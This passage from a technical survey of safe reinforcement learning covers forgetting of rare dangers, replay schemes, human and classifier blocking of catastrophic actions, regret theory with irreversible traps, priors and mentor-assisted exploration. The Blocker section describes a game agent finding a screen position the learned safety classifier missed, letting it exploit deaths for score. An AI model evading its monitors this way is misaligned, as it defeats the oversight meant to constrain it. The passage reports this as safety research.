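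Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, tried a different kind of repetition with a simulated car. Their agent still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps, which they attributed to forgetting. They stored the starting position of every episode that ended in a negative reward and began some later episodes from those positions. The current policy could then make the mistake again, so the agent trained on new experience instead of an old record. The agent drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

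Keeping the moments *before* an accident worked better in a racing simulator. In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*, Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022) trained agents to drive fast laps in *Gran Turismo Sport*, with a penalty for leaving the track. A lap takes about 1,200 steps, and good drivers seldom leave the track, so examples of leaving it became scarce in the buffer. With ordinary replay, the agents went through the forgetting cycle. They stayed on the track for a while, then began to cut corners, incurred penalties and went back to driving carefully.

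The remedy was to reserve 1% of a ten-million-step buffer for these events and draw 1% of each batch from it. Whenever a car left the track, then returned and stayed on it for two seconds, the system stored the last seven seconds of driving, or 70 steps. The reserved space could hold about 1,400 such episodes, and data from ordinary laps could not replace them.

Kompella and colleagues tested the policies at regular intervals late in training. With ordinary replay, 25.3% of them left the track. With the reserved buffer, 11.1% did, and the best lap times were about 0.15 seconds slower, on laps of nearly two minutes. The worst run with the reserved buffer stayed on the track more reliably than the best run without it.

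In a grid world with spikes and lava, the same researchers found that prioritised replay did not prevent forgetting either. This method replays records more often when the learner's current error on them is large. A record with no error under one policy may never be replayed, even if the policy later changes and the error returns. Agents with either ordinary or prioritised replay learned to finish the course from a starting square close to the spikes, but later lost this skill because they always trained from a different square. Agents with a buffer reserved for spike events kept the skill.

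These studies used different tasks and learning methods, so they can't be compared directly, but they fit Lipton and colleagues' view that the learner needs data from the approach to the accident as well as the accident itself. The racing scheme relies on the car returning to the track to trigger storage. After a fatal accident the car wouldn't return, so the system would need another way to save the record.

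### Blocking dangerous actions

If a learner cannot be relied on to remember a danger, an external safeguard can block its dangerous actions. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent play Atari games and block every catastrophic action before it took effect. The person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty for the one it had proposed. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker replaced the person, with its threshold set to favour blocking safe actions over allowing catastrophic ones.

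Losing a life in an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers chose which outcomes to count as catastrophes: the paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong, the agent shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and the agent dying on the first level of Road Runner, where the main danger is the pursuing Coyote. All of these can be avoided at the last moment, so the person overseeing the agent needed no skill at the games. Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well.

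Saunders and colleagues compared this with an agent that received the penalties but could act freely after the first phase. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the highest return the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. In Pong, they also investigated the cause.

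The researchers took an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker's protection and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe. The agent used A3C, an on-policy method with no replay buffer, and normally sampled its actions from the probabilities its network assigned. To separate this randomness from forgetting, they also tested a deterministic version that always took the most probable action. They ran each version with learning on and with learning off. The table shows attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors.

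| Policy | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.012 ± 0.004 | 0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Deterministic | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0 ± 0 |

With learning on, the deterministic policy attempted more catastrophes than the stochastic one, so random choices were not the main cause. The attempts stopped only when learning stopped. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still moved between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3 as it went on learning. Freezing the network can therefore keep the agent safe only if that probability is low at the time, and a frozen agent cannot adapt.

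The Blocker does not change after training, so it cannot forget in this way. In Pong it worked perfectly on agents of other designs, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The Blocker was less reliable in Road Runner, where agents can score more by dying. If an agent dies at the right moment on the first level, it repeats part of that level, where it earns more points than on the harder second level. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and let the Coyote catch it there. Its death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

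Saunders and colleagues suggest that the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike the others on the screen. The Blocker had learned from the states that an early policy visited, and the agent's later policy visited different ones. But they repaired the Blocker by spending 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, so those errors probably contributed too. Retraining cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. An agent without oversight died 0.005 times per frame, so the final version prevented about 98% of deaths.

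### What the labour costs

The researchers also worked out how long a person would have to watch. Their formula is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $C$ is the total time, $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the ratio was 166, and 120 examples were enough. This gives

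$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little over four hours.

The ratio was low because a new agent makes mistakes constantly. After 200,000 frames, this one had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and the ratio rose to about 100,000. If the agent had behaved that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or nearly a year of eight-hour shifts seven days a week, for a rule as simple as staying away from the bottom of the screen.

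A well-behaved agent produces few examples of danger to learn from, which causes both the forgetting cycle and the heavy human labour of oversight. An agent that learns faster can require more of this labour, because it stops making mistakes sooner. Dangers that appear late in a task also add to the labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing an agent until it had seen all the ledges in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms, would take at least a year.

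They suggest several ways to reduce the time a person must spend supervising. The agent could seek out catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them, or the classifier could learn from fewer examples. The person could also take breaks and return when the agent nears a danger or an unfamiliar area, but then the system that calls them back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Theorists have studied a related problem and proved formal guarantees for agents that ask a mentor.

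### Forgetting when old data leave the buffer

The experiments on fear and blocking used learners now about a decade old, but newer ones still forget. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. The first task was perpendicular parking, and the others used spaces at different angles. One agent used PPO, an on-policy method, and another used SAC, an off-policy method, with a buffer of one million steps.

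The PPO agent lost most of its skill at perpendicular parking as soon as it moved on to the second task. The SAC agent kept the skill until about step 1,250,000, which matches when its buffer was losing records of perpendicular parking. Those records began to leave at step 1,000,000 and would all have gone by step 1,500,000, so about half remained when performance started to fall. A third agent, which trained its policy inside a learned world model, lost the skill about as quickly as the PPO agent.

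The researchers changed the task here, but a buffer loses old records in the same way when only the agent's behaviour changes. When Nolle and colleagues mixed all four tasks throughout training, each agent did about as well on every task as it had when training on that task alone, so the networks were large enough to hold all the skills at once. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), an agent learned about an object that the experimenters later removed. Its world model showed no sign of forgetting the object while a large buffer still held the old records, but the model's error rose sharply when the experimenters emptied the buffer. Language models also forget during reinforcement learning, and *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that replay reduces this forgetting.

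*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) tries to protect the network instead of the data by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Nolle and colleagues added it to PPO and measured the change in success rate on earlier tasks by the end of training. The average change was −0.90 without EWC and −0.76 with the best settings they tried, where −1 means a fall from complete success to complete failure.

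An agent can forget safety rules as well as skills. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm close a faucet, push a button and shut a drawer, then repeat the sequence. A coffee mug stood in the way throughout, and the arm received a penalty for tipping it. One agent used constrained policy optimisation, the method of Achiam and colleagues, which takes such penalties into account at every update. Its penalties jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when it reached the button the second time, although the rule about the mug had never changed. Agents trained with other safe-learning methods forgot the rule less dramatically but rarely completed the tasks.

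EWC alone did not reduce the spill penalty, because it preserves the agent's earlier behaviour, whether or not that was safe. When Coursey and colleagues also subtracted five times the penalty from the reward, the agent largely kept the mug upright but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for constrained policy optimisation. One remedy they suggest is rehearsing safety-critical states from a replay buffer.

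### Separate buffers for unsafe experience

Rehearsal is difficult for an on-policy learner because, as Nolle and colleagues explain, records from an outdated policy may not help improve the current one. Coursey and colleagues found that mixing old experience into PPO's updates reduced a simulated running robot's final reward to about a quarter of its level under plain PPO.

A separate safety network avoids this difficulty, because whether a fall followed a given state and action does not depend on which policy was in charge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use this arrangement for a simulated four-legged robot. PPO trains the walking policy on fresh data, while a *safety critic* trains on stored data to predict whether the robot will stay up over the next several steps. They keep safe and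 unsafe experience in separate buffers, as Lipton and colleagues did, so that the critic does not forget failures once they become rare. Only 20% of each training batch comes from the safe buffer.

Intrinsic fear changes only the values the agent learns, so the agent may still choose a dangerous action. Ju and colleagues' system also uses its critic to change the action itself, by the smallest amount that keeps the predicted safety from dropping too fast. Five copies of the critic make separate predictions, and the system gives more weight to the pessimistic ones.

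In tests with noisy actions, sudden pushes and uneven ground, the robot completed more runs than one trained with PPO alone or with an alternative safety filter. The horizon involved the same trade-off as the fear radius. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. Shorter horizons missed failures that developed slowly, while a horizon of 50 steps made the system so cautious that it sometimes succeeded less often. These comparisons test the whole system, so they do not show how much the separate buffers contributed. The robot also filled its unsafe buffer by falling repeatedly in simulation, which a robot destroyed by its first fall could not do.

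## Why trial and error alone cannot make a learner safe from fatal states

Theorists have proved that no method of exploring can guarantee that a learner with only one life will find out which actions are fatal before it takes them, unless it has information from some other source.

### Two identical doors

Suppose the delivery robot starts work in a new building, in a lobby with two doors that it can't tell apart. One leads to a hall where the robot will earn a reward of 1 on every step for ever. The other leads to a lift shaft, where it will earn 0 for ever. The robot can't come back through either door. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

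Suppose the robot chooses the left door with probability $p$, and we compare its reward over $T$ steps with that of a robot that knows which building it is in. Our robot loses $(1-p)T$ on average if the hall is on the left, and $pT$ if it is on the right. These losses add up to $T$, so the expected loss is at least $T/2$ in one of the two buildings. Tossing a coin is the best the robot can do. A better algorithm would not help, because the first useful observation comes after the only choice that matters. The robot could also stay in the lobby. If waiting there gave a reward of 0.1 per step, the robot would be safe but would lose $0.9T$ in both buildings.

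Theorists call a set of possible environments *learnable* if there are policies whose average loss shrinks towards zero in every environment in the set as the agent's time horizon grows. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a pair of environments like these two buildings as its standard example of an unlearnable set. Each building would be easy on its own, but the robot fails because it doesn't know which one it is in and can't find out safely.

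### How regret guarantees avoid the problem

*Regret* is the reward a learner loses, over a stretch of time, compared with the best policy. If $g^*$ is the best possible long-run average reward per step, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T g^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, because its average regret per step then shrinks to zero. Researchers have proved that many algorithms achieve this. In the two-door example, however, regret grows in proportion to $T$, so each of these proofs must include an assumption that rules the example out.

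One such assumption is that somebody resets the agent. If a reset comes every 100 steps and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, a mistake can lose the agent at most 100 units of reward. The robot can try the left door in one episode and the right door in the next, and after that it has learned which door to take.

Another approach limits the loss in each round and compares the learner with the best policy *on the same sequence of situations*. This suits a program that forecasts rain, because a wrong forecast causes a loss today but doesn't change tomorrow's weather. The guarantee holds only if the learner's mistakes also have no effect on the situations it meets later. The limit alone doesn't protect the robot behind the wrong door, which can lose at most 1 per step but loses that much on every step.

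The third assumption is a communicating environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The important number is then the *diameter* $D$. For each pair of states, take the expected number of steps from one to the other by the quickest route. The diameter is the largest of these numbers, and it limits how long a mistake can take to undo. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, quote the guarantee for UCRL, a well-known algorithm. Apart from constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

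$$D\sqrt{\Gamma S A T},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $\Gamma$ the largest number of states that can follow any one action.

Suppose a repair crew needs 10,000 steps on average to get the robot out of the shaft. Then $D$ is at least 10,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, the robot cannot lose more than $T$ over $T$ steps, and the guarantee is weaker than this limit until $T$ exceeds $D^2$, which is at least 100 million steps. If no crew ever comes, $D$ is infinite and the guarantee never becomes useful.

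Recent theory still relies on this assumption, including *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025). The second paper calls the starting state "not important conceptually" under this assumption and often leaves it out of the equations. But for a robot that has just gone through one of the two doors, the starting state determines how much reward it can still get.

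Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, trace the difficulty of learning by acting to traps, and ask what an environment must be like for learning to succeed. The agent need not be able to return to every state, only to a high level of reward. They call an environment *recoverable* if the best long-run average reward is still achievable after any finite series of actions. Their main theorem also requires fast recovery. After $k$ wrong moves, an agent that then learned the truth must be able to catch up with one that had acted well all along, except for a loss that becomes negligible compared with $k$ as $k$ grows. Losing 100 after 10,000 wrong moves and 1,000 after a million would be acceptable, but losing half of $k$ every time would not. For any countable collection of such environments, they prove that a single policy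 achieves the best average reward in all of them. An environment with the lift shaft is not even recoverable.

### Telling a rare event from an impossible one

Fruit and colleagues began with a practical problem rather than a safety problem. The list of states in a task often includes some that the agent can never reach. In a standard simulated taxi task, 100 of the 500 listed states are unreachable. UCRL handles these states badly because it is *optimistic*, meaning it assumes the best about anything it hasn't tried. It assigns the highest possible reward to every state it has never visited, so it keeps looking for a way to get there. In the taxi task, its regret grew in proportion to time.

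To stop searching, a learner has to decide that some transition is impossible, and no finite record can prove that. As with the robot's safe trips along the shortcut, more tries without seeing the event only lower the highest probability that fits the data. The algorithm that Fruit and colleagues propose, TUCRL, uses a cut-off that changes with time. At step $t$, it ignores possible transitions from a state and action to unvisited states once it has tried that action there more than about

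$$\sqrt{\frac{t}{SA}}$$

times. If $SA = 100$, the cut-off is 10 tries at step 10,000, 100 tries at step one million and 1,000 tries at step 100 million. Because the cut-off keeps rising, a transition that the learner has ruled out eventually becomes possible again in its calculations, and it goes back for another look. In a small test problem these returns showed up as jumps in the regret, further and further apart. In the taxi problem TUCRL learned normally in spite of the unreachable states.

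Fruit and colleagues also prove that some such loss is unavoidable. Their example has two rooms. In the first, the agent can stay put and get a reward of 1/2 per step, or search for the way into the second room. Searching gives no reward and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ each time. The second room gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent knows all this except the value of $\varepsilon$, which may be zero.

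If $\varepsilon$ is zero, every search loses half a unit. An agent whose regret grows only with the logarithm of time, which UCRL achieves in communicating environments, can therefore make only about $\ln T$ searches in $T$ steps (leaving out constants). But if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, it needs about 100 searches for a good chance of finding the second room. It reaches 100 searches when $\ln T = 100$, or after about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ steps, and until then it loses about half a unit on every step. An agent that made $\sqrt{T}$ searches would reach 100 after 10,000 steps, but its regret would grow faster if there were no way through. By the theorem, any algorithm with logarithmic regret when the second room is unreachable must, for some small values of $\varepsilon$, first have losses that grow in proportion to time for a number of steps that is exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Fruit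 and colleagues recommend giving up the logarithmic regret.

In their example the rare event is a lucky one, so an agent that keeps searching loses only some reward. If each search instead carried a 1% risk of falling down a shaft, an agent that made $\sqrt{T}$ searches in $T$ steps would have a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps and about a 0.004% chance of surviving a million.

TUCRL was not designed for fatal states. Fruit and colleagues present it as needing no prior knowledge, but they assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. This allows for unreachable states but rules out reachable traps. They describe the assumption as fairly common in practice, since it holds for any task with resets, and they list a weaker version of it among their open questions. The assumption is false for a robot that can fall into a shaft and never get out. An optimistic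 robot would be in particular danger, because it would assign the highest possible reward to the unvisited shaft and try to reach it.

### An agent that has to try everything

Low regret is a strict standard because it compares the learner with one that acted well from the beginning. A weaker standard requires only that the agent *eventually* act as well as anyone could from its current position. Cohen and colleagues proved that even this weaker standard is dangerous to pursue.

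Write $h_{<t}$ for everything that has happened to the agent before step $t$. Let $V^\pi(h_{<t})$ be the discounted reward it can expect from then on if it follows policy $\pi$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could have from the same point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1,

$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

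in every *computable* environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired accuracy. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

Both values start from the agent's actual history. At the bottom of the lift shaft every policy earns nothing, so the gap between them is zero. As Cohen and colleagues put it, "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". A robot could therefore meet the standard by destroying itself on the first day, though the definition doesn't require it to.

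*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, the first agent that meets the strong standard. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow those it expects to learn more from. Because the total amount it has to learn is finite, its probability of exploring falls towards zero.

The later theorem concerns what all such agents must do. It makes one assumption about the real environment, called *No Heaven*, which is that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it never reaches a position from which it can expect almost all its rewards to be that high. The assumption is needed because an agent in such a position would have no reason to look for anything better.

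The main step in the proof is a lemma named "Try Everything". It concerns a recurring situation, such as standing in the corridor beside the shaft, and an action the robot could take there, such as cutting along the edge. Suppose the robot does this three times and then never again. Now imagine a second environment that matches the real one until the robot cuts along the edge for the fourth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. A program can describe this environment, so the robot must become optimal there too. Since it never makes the fourth attempt, it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, a fourth attempt in the corridor would always bring a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value doesn't approach 1, so the gap doesn't close and the robot is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works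 for any number of attempts, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent that keeps returning to the corridor must cut along the edge infinitely often.

The rest is short. Say that an event is *accessible infinitely often* if there is a recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and a fixed routine that would cause the event from there, within a set number of steps, with at least some probability $\varepsilon$ above zero. By the lemma, the agent carries out the routine again and again. The chance that the event has still not happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most

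$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which goes to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, as on the shortcut, the chance is about 0.005% after 10,000 attempts. So every event, with probability 1, either happens or stops being accessible. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version, about situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The theorem applies to any event, including the agent's own destruction. An agent that always avoids destruction must at some point lose any recognisable opportunity to bring it about, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *incapacitated*. They reason that a person or an autopilot with no means of destroying itself has lost a great deal of ordinary ability. This interpretation goes beyond the mathematics. If the caretaker puts a door on the lift shaft, the robot can no longer fall down it but is otherwise just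 as capable. Losing access to every possible form of destruction would be much more serious, though Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, under some definitions of destruction, this might happen for reasons unrelated to a loss of ability.

One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

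### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem concerns the limit of infinite time and sets no deadline by which the agent will try the fatal action, so an agent might run for its whole useful life without trying it.

The theorem also does not apply directly to most of the learners described so far, because epsilon-greedy exploration is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. If the exploration rate falls as $1/t$, for example, the agent may never learn about a feature of the environment that appears only at exponentially growing intervals. But an agent that explores at a fixed rate is still in danger. Each time it stands at the edge of the shaft, it has the same small chance of stepping off, so if it keeps returning there, it will eventually fall. The theorem shows that more sophisticated exploration doesn't remove the danger if its purpose is to guarantee optimal behaviour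 in every computable environment.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a *mentor*, which may be a person or a trusted policy. Mentee starts with a probability for every computable environment and for every mentor policy on a list of candidates, and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. At most steps it takes the action with the highest expected reward. At the others it hands control to the mentor, sometimes for several steps in a row. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor.

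Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If its chance of deferring to the mentor stayed above some fixed level, it would gain information without end, so that chance must go to zero. By then Mentee can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor took over and what will happen if Mentee continues as it is. If the mentor's way were better, Mentee would predict this and switch, so its value in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's.

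The researchers tested Mentee in a grid of 100 squares with walls, reward dispensers and traps. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one received −30 on every step from then on. With access to the traps' locations, the mentor avoided them but otherwise moved at random, so it was safe without being very good at the task. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor, and more than Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

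The test was small and the mentor never made a fatal mistake. Only Mentee's exploration is guaranteed to be safe, and Cohen and colleagues warn that acting on its own beliefs could still lead the agent to destruction if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The comparison with the mentor also starts from Mentee's current position, so the guarantee would hold even if Mentee were already in a trap, since the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues criticise earlier guarantees on these grounds and prove one that compares the agent with a mentor that started from the same state and chose every action itself.

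### Is the class of environments too broad?

The proof of the "Try Everything" lemma depends on an environment that no designer of a delivery robot would believe in, where a fourth walk along the edge of a lift shaft brings endless reward. A commenter on *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, an online discussion of the theorem, objected that the agent has to allow for universes whose laws of physics change tomorrow, while people can do well without such exhaustive exploration because they know this won't happen. Cohen answered that people are only "pretty sure" of it, and that more realistic kinds of doubt force the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

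The objection is right about the proof. If the designers remove every environment in which stepping over the edge could be beneficial, the robot no longer has to step over it. But a narrow set of environments is not necessarily a safe one. The two-door problem contains just two possible buildings, both ordinary, and no learner can be sure of doing well in both. Safety depends on whether the fatal action differs among the remaining environments and, if it does, whether the learner can identify it without taking it. If bad doors always had a red lamp above them, and the robot had already met red lamps above doors that led only to a shallow step, it might work out the rule in time. That would be learning by trial and error, but it would work only because the building was arranged so that the robot could learn about fatal mistakes from harmless ones.

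Rohin Shah, commenting in the same discussion, described a more cautious way to explore. Once an agent has a good model of the world, it can look for things it is unsure about but is confident will do no permanent harm. People do this when they try a new dish in a restaurant, unsure whether they will like it but confident that it won't kill them. This is sensible advice for an agent that already has such a model, but it doesn't explain where the confidence comes from, and an agent can't get all of it by testing permanent harms.

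Wei Dai asked why Cohen and colleagues had concluded that the field may need more theory about "parenting" artificial agents, rather than recommending Bayes-optimality over asymptotic optimality. A *Bayes-optimal* agent assigns each possible environment a starting probability, called its *prior*, and then maximises its expected reward. Bayes-optimality doesn't require the agent to do well in every environment, so the agent need not try everything. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on, or else it always gives 0. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, and divides the rest among the possible steps, with earlier ones more likely. Its discount factor is 0.9.

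At the first step, the second action has a 25% chance of paying 1 for ever. Trying it once and then going back to the first action if it fails has a value of

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

which beats the 0.5 that the agent gets by never trying. But suppose that it tries the second action at step 100 and receives nothing. The probability of "never" is now $102/103$, and one more attempt is worth at most

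$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455.$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries the second action again. If the rewards were due to start at step 200, it would never find out. The agent accepts that it may be wrong forever, and the same kind of acceptance keeps a person from testing whether they can fly.

Cohen agreed in the discussion that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one. He added that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for *some* prior, so Bayes-optimality by itself guarantees nothing. For example, a robot whose prior gives the left door a 90% chance of leading to the hall will go through it. That is a good bet if the prior is well founded, but if the shaft is on the left, the robot dies and never gets the chance to revise its beliefs. According to *computational complexity of rl with traps*,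 traps cause problems for criteria based on shrinking regret but leave Bayes-optimality well defined, though finding the Bayes-optimal action can then require a great deal of computation.

A prior can therefore protect a learner from some traps, but that protection doesn't come from the learner's own trial and error. The prior might have come from evolution, a designer or an earlier generation of broken robots.

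### The price of pessimism

If a wrong prior can be fatal, an agent might do better to assume the worst. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a decision theory for agents that cannot assign trustworthy probabilities to some possibilities. Such an agent rates each action by its expected reward in the worst of those possibilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small working version and tested it on what they call a trap bandit (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026).

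The agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the levers have no other effect. In a risky world, the lever that gives rewards more often also occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case, while the Bayesian agents start with a specific probability that the world is risky. The table shows regret at the end of a run for Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward.

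| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 0.65 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |

When most worlds are risky, a pessimistic learner does as well as one with a correct prior and avoids most of the damage that a badly wrong prior would cause. But its median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian's when most worlds are safe. These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the poorer lever in a safe world loses 0.4. If so, the pessimist typically pulled the poorer lever 99 times out of 100, even though the better one was harmless.

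The medians leave out the Bayesian's rare disasters, but including them doesn't change the result. An agent that expects safety loses about 600 in a risky world. If one world in 100 is risky, this adds about 6 to its average regret, which is still far below 39.6. A Bayesian agent can also be cautious. The figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped lever. An agent that thinks 1% of worlds are risky then expects about 0.6 from the lever that gives a reward more often, compared with 0.3 from the other. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the agent would expect about −0.3 and avoid the lever. So an agent with a correct prior and a correct estimate of the loss is already as cautious as it should be. Pessimism protects against a wrong prior, but in a mostly safe world the agent gives up more than half of the reward it could have earned.

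The trap in the experiment is much less severe than a real fatal state. It takes away 1,000 but lets the agent continue, so a Bayesian agent with the wrong prior can learn from its first catastrophe and change levers. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that infra-Bayesian theory was not meant to deal with traps. The theory addresses a different weakness of Bayesian agents, that the true environment may be missing from the set they consider.

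Even the pessimist had to pull the trapped lever, because it couldn't tell the two levers apart at the start. Its median regret of 9.6 in mostly risky worlds corresponds to a single pull of that lever. The pessimist could then avoid it because Aryal and colleagues had told the pessimist in advance that the lever that gave rewards more often might be dangerous. If a single pull had been fatal, a pessimist with no way to tell the levers apart would have been no safer than the robot in the lobby.

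## What a learner can be told: mentors, safe fallbacks and prior knowledge

The robot in the lobby doesn't know which door leads to the lift shaft, and it can't safely find out for itself. Someone who knew the building could tell it. But nobody can list every fatal action in every building beforehand, so researchers have studied more limited kinds of help. The robot might have a mentor to ask, an action that is always safe, or both a cautious policy to start from and a limit on how suddenly danger can increase.

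### Asking a mentor

Mentee, the agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor, keeps a probability for every computable environment, which no real machine could do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on the simpler idea that what a mentor does in one situation is probably safe in a similar one.

In their model, the agent sees an input $x_t$ at each step. It either picks an action $y_t$ itself or asks the mentor, who shows what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is therefore the product

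$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

A payoff of 0.999 at every step gives a product of only 0.37 over 1,000 steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

This is a much stricter measure than the usual one, which only requires regret per step to shrink towards zero. An agent that runs an extra risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each of $T$ steps would meet the usual measure, because the risk per step shrinks as $T$ grows. But at $T = 10{,}000$ that risk is 1%, and the chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the *total* regret to go to zero.

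The agent never observes its payoffs. A robot that gets past the shaft learns that it didn't fall, but not that its chance of falling was 0.001. Everything it knows about danger comes from the mentor's answers, and to use an answer somewhere else it needs an assumption called *local generalisation*. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, then for some constant $L$

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

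The left-hand side is the change in risk when the learner copies at $x$ what the mentor did at $x'$. If $L$ is 0.1 per metre and $x'$ is half a metre from $x$, copying the mentor adds at most five percentage points of risk.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

Local generalisation alone is not enough to keep the agent alive. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly dies where the mentor would certainly survive.

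Their proof uses inputs drawn uniformly at random from the interval between 0 and 1, which is divided into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is safe at both ends of the section, but its payoff falls to $1 - L/(2f)$ in the middle, the lowest value that local generalisation allows. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe, so an answer in one section doesn't help the learner in any other.

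Suppose $L = 1$ and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps divided into 10,000 sections. It asks no questions in at least 9,000 of the sections. It has to guess there, so it acts wrongly on about 450,000 steps. A wrong action carries an average risk of $1/(4f)$, or 1 in 40,000. The risks add up to 11.25, and the chance of survival is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

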